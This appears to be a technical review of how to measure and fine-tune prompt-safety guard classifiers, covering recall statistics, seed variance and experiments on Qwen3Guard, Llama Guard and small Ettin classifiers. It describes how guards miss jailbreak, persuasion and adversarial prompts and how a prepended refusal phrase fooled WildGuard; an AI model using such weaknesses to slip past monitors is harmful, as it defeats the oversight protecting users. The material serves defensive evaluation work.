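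The most useful figure is therefore recall at the false-positive rate the operator can accept. If this figure is unchanged but recall at the old threshold has fallen, the scores have shifted relative to the threshold, and recalibrating will fix the drop. If this figure has fallen, the classifier has become worse at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones near that false-positive rate, even if AUROC is unchanged or higher.

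### How much could be chance

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, fine-tuning raised Qwen3Guard's recall on one group of requests from 24% to 89%. A change that large doesn't need a significance test. Most changes are smaller, and those do need one because a stress set is only a sample of the prompts it represents.

For a single recall figure, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range. If a guard flags a share p of n harmful prompts, the 95% interval is

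(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 270 of 300 prompts (90%), this gives 86.1% to 92.9%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly near 100%, where guards often score. If a guard misses nothing, the formula gives an interval of zero width.

When a classifier misses none of n harmful prompts, the "rule of three" is a quick alternative. It puts the true miss rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n prompts is (1 − m)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when m is about 3/n. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists an F1 of 100 for the guard PolyGuard-Qwen-7B on SimpleSafetyTests. That set has only 100 prompts, so the guard could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones. Several other guards score 99.5, which corresponds to a single miss.

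The benign pool should also be large, because the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate is wide when the pool is small. If a guard flags 1% of 10,000 benign prompts, or 100 prompts, the interval for its true false-positive rate is 0.8% to 1.2%. If it flags 1% of 300, or three prompts, the interval is 0.3% to 2.9%, so two guards matched on a pool of that size may have quite different true rates.

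Comparing two versions of a classifier on the same prompts requires a different calculation. Suppose both versions are set to the same false-positive rate, and recall on 300 harmful prompts falls from 90% to 85% after fine-tuning.

| | Flagged after | Missed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 250 | 20 | 270 |
| Missed before | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 255 | 45 | 300 |

The two versions scored the same prompts and agreed on 275 of them. Comparing their Wilson intervals, which are 86.1% to 92.9% and 80.5% to 88.6% and overlap, does not account for this pairing. Neither does a test for two separate samples, which would give a p-value of about 0.06.

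McNemar's test uses only the 25 prompts whose verdict changed. If fine-tuning had no effect on recall, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of five or fewer gains would be 0.0020. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives an exact p-value of about 0.004, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning reduced recall. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) argues that the exact test is too cautious and recommends two alternatives. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.0025 here. The large-sample version uses the statistic (20 − 5)²/25 = 9, which gives a p-value of 0.0027, so all three versions support the same conclusion.

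The p-value depends on both the net loss and the number of prompts whose classification changed. If the guard had lost 15 prompts and gained none, recall would still have fallen from 90% to 85%, but the exact p-value would be 0.00006. With 45 lost and 30 gained, the same drop would have a p-value of about 0.11.

The tester should also report an interval for the difference, because a p-value doesn't give the size of the loss. With b prompts lost and c gained, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 1.6 points here, and the 95% interval for the loss is 1.8 to 8.2 points.

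The interval matters most when someone wants to claim that fine-tuning did no harm. Suppose the guard had lost eight prompts and gained five. The exact p-value would be 0.58, but the 90% interval would run from a three-point loss to a one-point gain. If the operator had decided in advance to accept a loss of no more than two points, they could not conclude from this test that the guard stayed within that limit. When Alderete and colleagues compared training methods, they likewise fixed a margin of two points before any run and called two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% interval fell inside it.

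All these calculations assume the prompts are independent. If a stress set of 300 prompts contains three versions of each request, it may provide only 100 separate pieces of evidence. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* presents each request at three levels of bluntness and calculates its intervals by resampling whole requests instead of individual wordings.

### Variation between training runs

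McNemar's test can show that one particular fine-tuned model lost recall, but not that the training recipe caused the loss, because another model trained with the same recipe might not have lost any. Fine-tuning involves random choices, mainly the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. A number called the seed controls them, and changing it produces a slightly different model.

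Differences between seeds can be as large as the effects testers look for. In the small classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained, the standard deviation of balanced accuracy between seeds was 0.4 to 2.0 points on familiar data. Recall at a fixed threshold probably varies more, because a run that flags more prompts of every kind gains recall but loses accuracy on benign prompts, and these changes partly cancel in balanced accuracy.

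If the standard deviation is two points, about one run in 40 will land four points or more below the recipe's average. When the starting point is a released guard, only the fine-tuned side varies from run to run. When a tester compares two training recipes, both sides vary, and the standard deviation of the difference between single runs rises to 2.8 points. In a simulation that Alderete and colleagues cite, comparisons with one run on each side showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real improvements.

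More runs make smaller differences detectable, though the improvement is slow. The smallest difference between two recipes that a comparison will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 × σ × √(2/k), where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and k is the number of runs per recipe. If σ is two points, the smallest detectable difference is 7.9 points with one run per recipe, 3.5 with five and 2.0 with fifteen.

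Five runs on 300 prompts are not equivalent to 1,500 prompts, because all five may misclassify the same unusual prompts. The tester should calculate the change in recall for each run and report the average and the spread. The paired test is still right for the model that will be deployed, using that model's own verdicts, provided nobody chose the model because it did best on the stress set.

### Results by category and source

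Average recall can hide a severe loss in one area. *HazardAuditor* (2026), which trains a guard for agents that operate computers, reports 81.3% recall on 3,200 unsafe queries. Recall was 96.5% on malicious code but only 43.0% on resource abuse.

False positives need the same breakdown. In the Prompt Guard 2 test, the overall false-positive rate after the third epoch was 4.7%, but the guard flagged 47% of benign Wikipedia texts and no more than 3% of benign texts from any other source. After the first epoch, it had flagged none of the benign Wikipedia texts. The scores had therefore shifted mainly on Wikipedia texts, and a new overall threshold would have affected the sources very unequally.

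Small categories limit what a breakdown by category can show. Recall of 90% on 30 prompts has a Wilson interval of 74% to 97%, and the exact McNemar test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six verdicts change. Testing many categories can also produce false alarms. With ten independent categories and no real change, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one will reach p < 0.05. Testers who are worried about particular categories should name them in advance and collect enough prompts for each. They should treat an unexpected drop in recall in any other category as a reason to write new prompts and test again.

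### Diagnosing an apparent loss

Before concluding that fine-tuning has damaged a guard, the tester should rule out simpler explanations. Unparsed verdicts and truncated prompts are the easiest to check for, because the checks need no new training or labels.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift | Recall and the false-positive rate fall together | Set both versions to the same false-positive rate; recall recovers |
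| Worse ranking | Recall is lower even at a matched false-positive rate | Apply McNemar's test to the matched verdicts; compare recall at several false-positive rates as well as AUROC |
| Changed label policy | Lost prompts are mostly borderline or from one category | Have people relabel the lost and gained prompts under the new policy without seeing the verdicts |
| Truncated prompts | Losses are mostly among long prompts | Count prompts over the length limit; rescore them with a higher limit; compare the versions on short prompts alone |
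| Unparsed verdicts | Some outputs match neither label | Count these outputs separately and read them; score the verdict word's probability instead |
| Seed noise | The loss appears in some runs and not in others | Repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds; compare the average loss with the spread |

Unparsed verdicts can badly distort measured performance. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, tested a fine-tuned model that sorts security logs by type of threat. Their strict parser looked for the field name "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type", so its accuracy was measured as 0%. A more tolerant parser gave 76% on the same 50 outputs. Fine-tuning makes such mismatches more likely because it can change how a decoder words its answer.

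Fine-tuning can stop a guard model from giving usable verdicts. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned IBM's Granite Guardian on 2,000 harmless examples of instruction-following. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and their keyword check could not classify any of its answers as refusing or complying. The test had only 20 prompts, but it shows why testers should report unparsed outputs separately, since a guard that writes nonsense needs a different repair from one that confidently labels harmful prompts benign.

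When the two versions use different templates, the longer template leaves less room for the prompt, and any resulting truncation is easy to overlook. Alderete and colleagues, whose formats had different length limits, repeated their comparison on prompts short enough to fit every format.

A changed label policy is the hardest cause to assess, because the guard may be classifying prompts just as its new training data labels them. A policy change can also raise a model's score on one test set and lower it on another. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, counting "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe raises the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the original Aegis test set. Only relabelling the lost prompts can show how many of them the operator still wants to block.

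## How classifiers trained from a general-purpose model do on unfamiliar prompts

Developers who fine-tune an existing guard can compare its recall with the original's, but those who train a classifier from a general-purpose model have no earlier guard to compare it with. Alderete and colleagues found that two base models had a balanced accuracy of about 50% before training for the task, the same as guessing, so they compared their trained classifiers with the most obvious alternative, a larger model that had instructions but no training for the task. The trained classifiers mostly did better than the larger model on prompts like their training data, but they did worse on two of three unfamiliar collections.

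### The experiment

The base models came from Ettin, a family of open models whose developers trained encoders and decoders of equal size on the same text. Alderete and colleagues trained the 400-million-parameter encoder and decoder on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. They trained the decoder in three output formats: a classification head, a one-word verdict, and a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder can't generate text, so they trained it only with the classification head. They trained each combination with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, using 15 seeds for most classifiers and nine for those that gave reasons.

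The larger model, Ministral 3 8B Instruct, was told to answer "unsafe" if a prompt requested harmful content and "safe" otherwise. The tests used 1,709 prompts from Aegis 2.0 (after removing those that also appeared in training), 15,000 from WildJailbreak, 10,165 from ToxicChat, and 15,000 benign and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench. No threshold was tuned for any of these datasets.

The first three columns of results show balanced accuracy, and the last two show the share of prompts flagged. Figures for the trained classifiers are averages over seeds.

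| Classifier | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench toxic, flagged | OR-Bench benign, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 89.0% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, head, full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 92.7% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, head, full | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 72.4% | 53.3% |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 81.8% | 66.0% |
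| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 73.9% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 88.4% | 29.1% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 93.0% | 34.2% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 94.7% | 2.6% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict and reason | 77.1% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 93.1% | 2.0% |
| Prompted 8B, more probable label word | 78.9% | 77.9% | 84.0% | 94.7% | 2.6% |

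On Aegis 2.0, the trained classifiers scored 78.0% to 84.6% and the 8B scored 76.8% to 78.9%. Among the classifiers with heads, only the fully fine-tuned encoder clearly beat the 8B's one-word verdict, by 7.8 points (95% interval 3.5 to 12.1). The other three led by 1.2 to 5.8 points, which is too little to be sure of because the 8B's score depends on how its instructions are worded.

On WildJailbreak the order reversed, and every trained classifier scored below every version of the 8B. On ToxicChat the two groups overlapped.

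### What the unfamiliar prompts show

The two OR-Bench columns need to be read together, because a guard can do well on either one without telling toxic prompts from benign ones. A guard that flagged every prompt, for example, would have perfect recall. The untrained encoder had the lowest false-positive rate in the table, flagging only 1.5% of the benign prompts, but it also flagged only 1.2% of the toxic ones. The trained classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of the benign prompts, at least ten times the 8B's share, and still caught fewer of the toxic ones (72.4% to 93.0%, compared with 93.1% to 94.7%).

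The WildJailbreak figures are harder to interpret because a low balanced accuracy could come from missed harmful prompts, flagged benign ones or both. Alderete and colleagues don't report recall at the default threshold, but they report in their appendix that the 8B model flagged 4.85% of the benign prompts. Its balanced accuracy was 77.7%, so its recall must have been 2 × 77.7 − 95.15, or about 60%, which means that even the better model missed about four in ten harmful prompts.

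A similar calculation isn't possible for the trained classifiers because their false-positive rates are missing. Balanced accuracy gives only the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which was 39 points for the best classifier and nine for the worst. The best could have caught 60% of harmful prompts while flagging 21% of benign ones, or 80% while flagging 41%. These results show that the trained classifiers were worse than the 8B at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, but not that they missed more harmful prompts.

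The appendix also compares the four classifiers with heads to the 8B's one-word verdict, setting each classifier's threshold to match the 8B's recall on the same test set. The classifiers then flagged 20% to 50% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, compared with 4.85% for the 8B, and 30% to 87% of OR-Bench's, compared with 2.65%. On ToxicChat, they flagged 4.4% to 16.5%, compared with 6.9% for the 8B. The 6.9% counts answers with neither label as errors. Excluding those answers, the 8B flagged 3.9% and the best of the four classifiers flagged 6.4%.

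Some results also varied widely between training runs. On OR-Bench's benign prompts, the standard deviation between seeds was 9 to 20 points, compared with at most two points on Aegis 2.0. A developer who trains one classifier and checks it only on familiar data could end up with a false-positive rate on hard benign prompts far above or below the average in the table.

### Possible causes

All four classifiers with heads ranked prompts less accurately than the 8B did on the three unfamiliar collections, so thresholds set too low don't explain their false positives. The table shows AUROC for the best and worst of the four on WildJailbreak.

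| Test set | Prompted 8B | Encoder, full | Decoder, head, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.862 | 0.927 | 0.871 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.560 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.835 |
| OR-Bench, both sets | 0.994 | 0.918 | 0.653 |
| Forum prompts | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.820 |

On WildJailbreak, the decoder's ranking was only slightly better than chance. The encoder did much better, even though it was the same size and had the same training prompts and pretraining text, so the choice of base model matters.

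The fifth test set consists of forum prompts, labelled by whether they are jailbreak templates rather than whether they are harmful. The trained classifiers ranked these prompts about as well as the 8B model did. They may have learned to recognise the form of an attack better than the harm in a request. But about a third of the forum prompts also appear in the Aegis 2.0 training data, so the classifiers may just have been familiar with them.

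Putting Aegis 2.0 prompts in capitals lowered the classifiers' balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 points, while changing spacing and quotation marks barely affected how the classifiers compared with one another. Capitals change how the model splits text into tokens, so the drop may be weak evidence of how the classifiers handle ordinary rewording.

Alderete and colleagues suspect that repeated unsafe prompts in the Aegis 2.0 training data, which brought the unsafe share to 59.1%, contributed to the false positives, but they did not retrain without the repeats. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the repeats would raise a score from 0.42 to 0.50, enough to flag some borderline benign prompts. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so it can't explain the false positives that remained at matched recall.

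The classifiers with heads received only the first 256 tokens of each prompt, and the decoders that generated a verdict received only the first 128. About 81% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts are longer than 128 tokens and 19% are longer than 256, so truncation may have hidden the harmful part from the generating decoders. But truncation is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because the 8B model received at most 211 tokens and no OR-Bench prompt in the test exceeded 128.

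The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. At the rates chosen in advance, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by two to three points on Aegis 2.0, except when the decoder also learned to write reasons. The researchers then tried six rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation prompts. LoRA did best at a quarter of its original rate, where it gained 3.4 points, while full fine-tuning gained 0.2. With the new rates, the two methods scored 84.4% and 84.1% on the test prompts, which met the two-point margin for equivalence.

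LoRA's apparent disadvantage on the encoder therefore came from a poor learning rate. Nobody has reported how the retuned encoders do on unfamiliar prompts. The fully fine-tuned encoder was already close to its best validation score at the original rate, but it flagged 27% of OR-Bench's benign prompts. A better rate might help the LoRA classifiers more than it helps the fully fine-tuned one, though the best rate for familiar prompts may not be best for unfamiliar ones.

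Of all the changes, adding reasons to the training data affected the decoder most. The 8B wrote a one-sentence reason for each training prompt after seeing its human label, and the decoder learned to produce the verdict and then the reason. The reason can't influence a verdict already written, so any benefit must come from training. With LoRA, adding the reason raised balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak from 55.7% to 69.0%. On OR-Bench, the share of benign prompts flagged fell from 66.0% to 29.1%, while recall on toxic prompts rose from 81.8% to 88.4%.

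To find out what in the reasons helped, Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA decoder with three substitutes.

| What followed the verdict in training | Aegis 2.0, balanced accuracy | OR-Bench benign, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| One fixed sentence, the same every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason written for another prompt, with any label | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
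| The reason written for that prompt | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but did not improve accuracy, so extra length alone does not explain the gain. Reasons taken from other prompts kept 42% of the gain on Aegis 2.0, or 60% if the labels matched, so the rest seems to depend on the reason being specific to its prompt. It is less clear why mismatched reasons help at all. The decoder learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and got almost no training signal from it afterward, while the mismatched reasons stayed unpredictable and kept providing one. Alderete and colleagues suggest that LoRA may benefit from this continuing signal, but they have not tested this directly.

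The size of the gain is also uncertain. Halving the learning rate of the decoder that gave only a verdict raised its score on Aegis 2.0 to 80.4%, which cuts the benefit of the reasons from 4.0 points to 2.3. The version with reasons was not retuned. The 8B model used for comparison also generated the reasons, so training on them may have made the decoder classify prompts more like that model.

Another possible cause is that the other test sets define harm differently from Aegis 2.0, but nobody has tested this here. Relabelling a sample of the flagged OR-Bench prompts under the Aegis 2.0 policy would show how much this matters. The researchers tested on unfamiliar prompts only at the end of training, so it is also unknown whether the gap grows during training.

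### How far the result generalises

The study doesn't show that prompting is generally better than training, because the prompted 8B model is about twenty times larger than the trained models and comes from another family. Its pretraining data may also have included the public test sets. A fairer test would compare an 8B model given instructions with the same model after fine-tuning. The trained classifiers were also all trained on one dataset, and a dataset with more adversarial and deceptively harmless prompts might have produced much better classifiers.

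The paper is a preprint, and most of its authors work at Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems. In its favour, the researchers chose their main analyses before the runs and listed their later corrections. The comparison with the 8B is broad enough that small errors are unlikely to reverse the result, especially on OR-Bench.

Results for released guards partly support this. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised systems with six general models asked to classify prompts as harmful or benign. The test used 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.926, and the best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, had 0.820. Half of the score depends on passing benign prompts, and a quarter each on recall for direct and jailbreak prompts, so a system that never flags anything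 gets 0.5.

This comparison provides limited evidence about trained classifiers. NeMo ran on GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt, so the systems competing for first place were prompted models. Some of the other systems were detectors for jailbreaks or injected instructions, and LLM Guard caught almost no direct harmful requests. A companion post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, defends testing them this way because a deployed filter has to handle every kind of misuse. The test is reasonable for a buyer, but it can't show how well a classifier would do after training on harmful requests.

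Llama Guard 4, a trained guard with 12 billion parameters, is a closer match. In Mariaccia and colleagues' results, it caught an average of about 63% of direct harmful prompts across the 11 harm categories, compared with 75% to 86% for the general models. The thresholds weren't matched, so some of this gap may be because the guard flags fewer prompts overall, whether harmful or not.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark from an overlapping group, found a different result on direct requests. It tested 33 systems, including newer guards, on 1,100 harmful and 300 benign prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, with its "controversial" label counted as harmful. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%, and the difference in recall was not significant. A trained guard can therefore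 match a much larger general model on clear cases. But the set leaves out borderline prompts and includes only unambiguous benign ones, so it doesn't test the kind of prompt on which the small classifiers did worst.

General models again did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues put both harmful and benign requests into jailbreak formats and labelled each by the underlying request. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. The pattern on WildJailbreak was similar, but the specialised systems that Waibl and colleagues tested were dedicated jailbreak and injection detectors. They did not include Qwen3Guard, so a strong guard for harmful content might do better.

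Size and familiarity with machine-written text may both have given the 8B an advantage over the small classifiers, and *BELLS-O* also offers evidence on each. Among prompted Ministral models, the 14-billion-parameter version flagged 9.7% of benign prompts in jailbreak formats and the 3-billion version flagged 29.3%, although the larger one also had slightly lower recall. As for familiarity, the 3-billion Ministral's recall on direct requests fell from 97% to 94% after Waibl and colleagues paraphrased 380 harmful prompts that another Mistral model had written. If the whole drop came from those prompts, recall on them fell by about nine points, which would be too small an effect to explain the gap on OR-Bench's benign prompts.

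The effect of size is less clear among trained guards. In its developers' own tests, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) had the second-highest average F1 for classifying prompts, ahead of guards with 4 billion parameters.

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, also found that small classifiers outperformed some larger models on unfamiliar benchmarks. They trained Ettin encoders to judge a model's responses. The 400-million-parameter version had an F1 of 0.449, above Llama Guard 4 (0.385) and a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.319) but below the three best prompted judges (0.615 to 0.767). The result is weak evidence about prompt guards. They say that their test labels describe the prompts, not the responses, but going by their precision and recall figures, only 4% to 5% of the rows counted as harmful, which looks too low for prompts from two safety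 benchmarks.

Small classifiers remain attractive because they are fast. Jeon and colleagues measured about 50 classifications per second for the 400-million-parameter encoder and 1.1 for Llama Guard 4 on the same hardware. They suggest using an encoder as a first filter and sending harder cases to a larger model. If only flagged prompts go to the larger model, it can clear many of the false positives, but it doesn't receive the harmful prompts that the encoder passed, so the combined system's recall can't exceed the encoder's.

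## What further training does to an existing guard's recall

A released guard already catches some harmful prompts, so further training can reduce its recall as well as raise it. In the most informative experiment so far, both effects occurred in the same model. Training on harmful requests in their original wording barely changed average recall on unfamiliar test sets but cut recall on adversarial prompts by 12 points. Rewording the training requests avoided that loss but made the guard perform worse on harmless prompts.

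### Training Qwen3Guard on three wordings of each request

Sripad Karne ran this experiment for *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne took 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT and used a language model to produce three versions of each. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version names it neutrally, and the blunt version spells out the harm or the intent. The original request served as the version it most resembled. Two judge models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing and differed clearly in explicitness, and 242 requests needed more than one attempt to pass.

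Two people also checked 100 of the sets. They found the request unchanged in 97% and 100% of them, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they ranked all the versions in the intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% for guessing. The indirect versions are clearly different from the others, but the direct and blunt versions are hard to tell apart.

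Karne trained on 450 requests and kept the other 197 for testing, so the training data contained no wording of any test request. Each version of the guard received one pass of LoRA training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless rows, with three seeds. Karne then reset each version's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

The first test of recall used indirect wordings of the 105 held-out requests that Gemma 4 31B, the main model in the experiment, answered at least once in eight attempts. The second used 24 harmful sets from outside the training data. Of these, 21 come from SORRY-Bench, which presents the same requests in many styles, including slang, translations, ciphers and five persuasion techniques. The other three, from WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat, make up the adversarial group. Karne removed prompts that closely matched any training text, including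 313 of WildJailbreak's 2,000.

The first four results columns show recall, and the last two show the share of benign prompts flagged. All figures are averages over three seeds.

| Added training data | Held-out indirect requests | All 24 sets | Persuasion | Adversarial | Benign, indirect wording | XSTest, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 23.8% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 68.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
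| Original wordings | 42.2% | 46.1% | 11.6% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Original wordings, plus OR-Bench | 3.5% | 33.4% | 0.0% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful rewrites | 97.8% | 64.0% | 58.3% | 77.2% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Rewrites under both labels | 88.9% | 55.3% | 36.1% | 69.3% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Rewrites under both labels, plus OR-Bench | 91.4% | 44.1% | 3.5% | 43.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| Rewrites under both labels, harm-word prompts and distillation | 87.6% | 52.4% | 23.4% | 74.4% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

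Training on the original wordings raised average recall by 1.9 points, which could be chance. The most important change was an 11.7-point fall in adversarial recall. The three adversarial sets make up only an eighth of the average, so this fall lowered the average by just 1.5 points, and a tester who reported only the average would have missed it.

Adding OR-Bench's hard benign prompts to the training data is an obvious way to try to reduce false positives. Karne added 1,350 of them, labelled safe. When they were combined with the original wordings, adversarial recall fell to 26.8%, and the guard caught none of the persuasion prompts. Combining them with the rewrites lowered adversarial recall by 25 points, but recall on the held-out indirect requests stayed at about 90%. A test that held out requests but not whole datasets would have missed this drop.

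The added prompts doubled the data, so these versions also trained for twice as many steps. But another version, trained for the same number of steps on harmless prompts containing harm words instead of OR-Bench, kept its average recall at 53.1%. The content of the OR-Bench prompts therefore explains the drop in recall better than the extra training does.

Training on harmful rewrites alone gave the highest recall in every column, but the guard then flagged 16.1% of indirectly worded benign prompts. Adding benign prompts rewritten in the same three ways reduced this to 1.1%, but also removed about half of the gain in average recall and most of the gain on adversarial prompts.

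### Styles that appear under only one label

Karne's explanation is that the guard uses a style as a shortcut when it has seen that style under only one label. When it trains only on harmful rewrites, every indirect prompt it sees is unsafe, so it learns to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. OR-Bench prompts are also indirect and touch on harmful subjects, but are labeled safe, so training on them teaches the guard to let through a style that persuasive requests and jailbreaks largely share. When the guard trains on the original wordings, harm words appear almost only in unsafe prompts, which would explain the false positives on XSTest.

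The earlier steering test supports this explanation. Karne shifted the untouched guard's activations towards blunter wording, which made the guard flag more requests. Even with the part of the shift along the guard's own harm direction removed, a shift the size of the average difference between indirect and blunt wordings raised the share of indirect requests flagged from 26% to 85%. But the test covered only one guard and one kind of intervention, and removing a single direction can't rule out that the shift carried other information about harm.

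The shortcut may also rely on signs of machine writing. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, so a language model wrote nearly all the indirect versions used in training and testing. Signs of machine writing could reveal the label when only harmful prompts went through the rewriter. Some of the 16.1% false-positive rate may come from the guard reacting to machine-written text, and some of its recall on held-out requests may come from familiarity with the rewriter. The 24 outside sets are better evidence because this rewriter didn't produce them.

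*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortcut in guards that judge answers. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". Adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful answer changed WildGuard's verdict to unharmful in up to 38% of cases, compared with under 1% when the added sentence was unrelated.

### How much of the gain a lower threshold would give

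Before fine-tuning, an operator should check how the original guard performs at a lower threshold. Karne reports results at several thresholds, which allow this comparison.

| Version of Qwen3Guard | WildChat prompts flagged | Recall, held-out indirect requests | Recall, all 24 sets | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1% | 24% | 44% | 0.4% |
| Untouched | 2% | 45% | 53% | 1.6% |
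| Untouched | 5% | 62% | 62% | 8.0% |
| Rewrites under both labels | 1% | 89% | 55% | 9.4% |
| Same, with harm-word prompts and distillation | 1% | 88% | 52% | 4.8% |

With its threshold set to flag 2% of WildChat prompts, the untouched guard has about the same average recall on the outside sets as the fine-tuned versions set to flag 1%, and it flags far fewer of XSTest's safe prompts. The fine-tuned versions have a large advantage only on the held-out indirect requests, which most resemble their training data. Fine-tuning would therefore help a lot if an operator receives many indirect requests and few harmless ones with alarming words, but a security firm might do better to lower the untouched guard's threshold.

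The gain is also uneven across the sets. If the overall figure is a simple mean of the 24 sets, the five persuasion sets account for about half of the 11-point gain from rewrites under both labels. The adversarial sets account for almost none of it, because recall on them rose by only 1.1 points.

The benign prompts used in training also affect the comparison. Karne took them from WildChat, which also supplied the calibration prompts, but used different prompts for each purpose. An earlier run used benign prompts from OpenAssistant instead, and every fine-tuned guard needed a threshold above 0.99 to flag only 1% of WildChat prompts. In that run, the guard trained on original wordings did worse than the guard with no further training. Fine-tuning can apparently make a guard score benign prompts too high when they come from any source missing from its new training data.

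On another 2,000 WildChat prompts, the untouched guard flagged 1.4% and the one trained on original wordings flagged 0.6%, although both had flagged 1% of the calibration pool. The untouched guard therefore had a somewhat looser effective threshold on these prompts, which may explain part of its higher adversarial recall.

Every new training run needs its own threshold too. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, trained the same classifier with five seeds and chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data for each run. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Copying a threshold from one run to another could change recall drastically, even if both runs ranked the prompts equally well.

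### The same training on Llama Guard 3

Karne repeated five of the versions on Llama Guard 3 8B, with the same data and training settings.

| Added training data | Recall, held-out indirect requests | Recall, all 24 sets | Benign, indirect wording, flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 4.8% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Original wordings | 40.6% | 36.3% | 0.1% | 37.3% |
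| Harmful rewrites | 99.0% | 58.8% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Rewrites under both labels | 90.5% | 44.0% | 1.3% | 29.6% |
| Rewrites under both labels, harm-word prompts and distillation | 90.2% | 47.5% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

As with Qwen3Guard, training on harmful rewrites alone gave the highest recall but many false positives on indirect wording, and adding harmless rewrites removed nearly all of those false positives. However, fine-tuning increased false positives on XSTest much more than it did for Qwen3Guard. Even the best fine-tuned version flagged 13.3% of XSTest's safe prompts, about eight times the share flagged by the original guard.

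The replication does not cover the OR-Bench versions, so the evidence that training on hard benign prompts can ruin a guard's recall comes from Qwen3Guard alone. It also reports only the average for the outside sets, so it is unclear whether training on original wordings lowers Llama Guard 3's adversarial recall.

### Training on harmless instructions

In a paper published in the AAAI Summer Symposium Series, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Granite Guardian and two other guards on harmless examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. This was meant to imitate an operator adapting a guard to a new domain, and it left Granite Guardian without usable verdicts. The table shows the share of the 20 harmful test prompts that each guard refused, according to a keyword search of its output. The last column shows the share of outputs that fitted neither refusal nor compliance.

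| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unclassified, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% → 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% → 75% |

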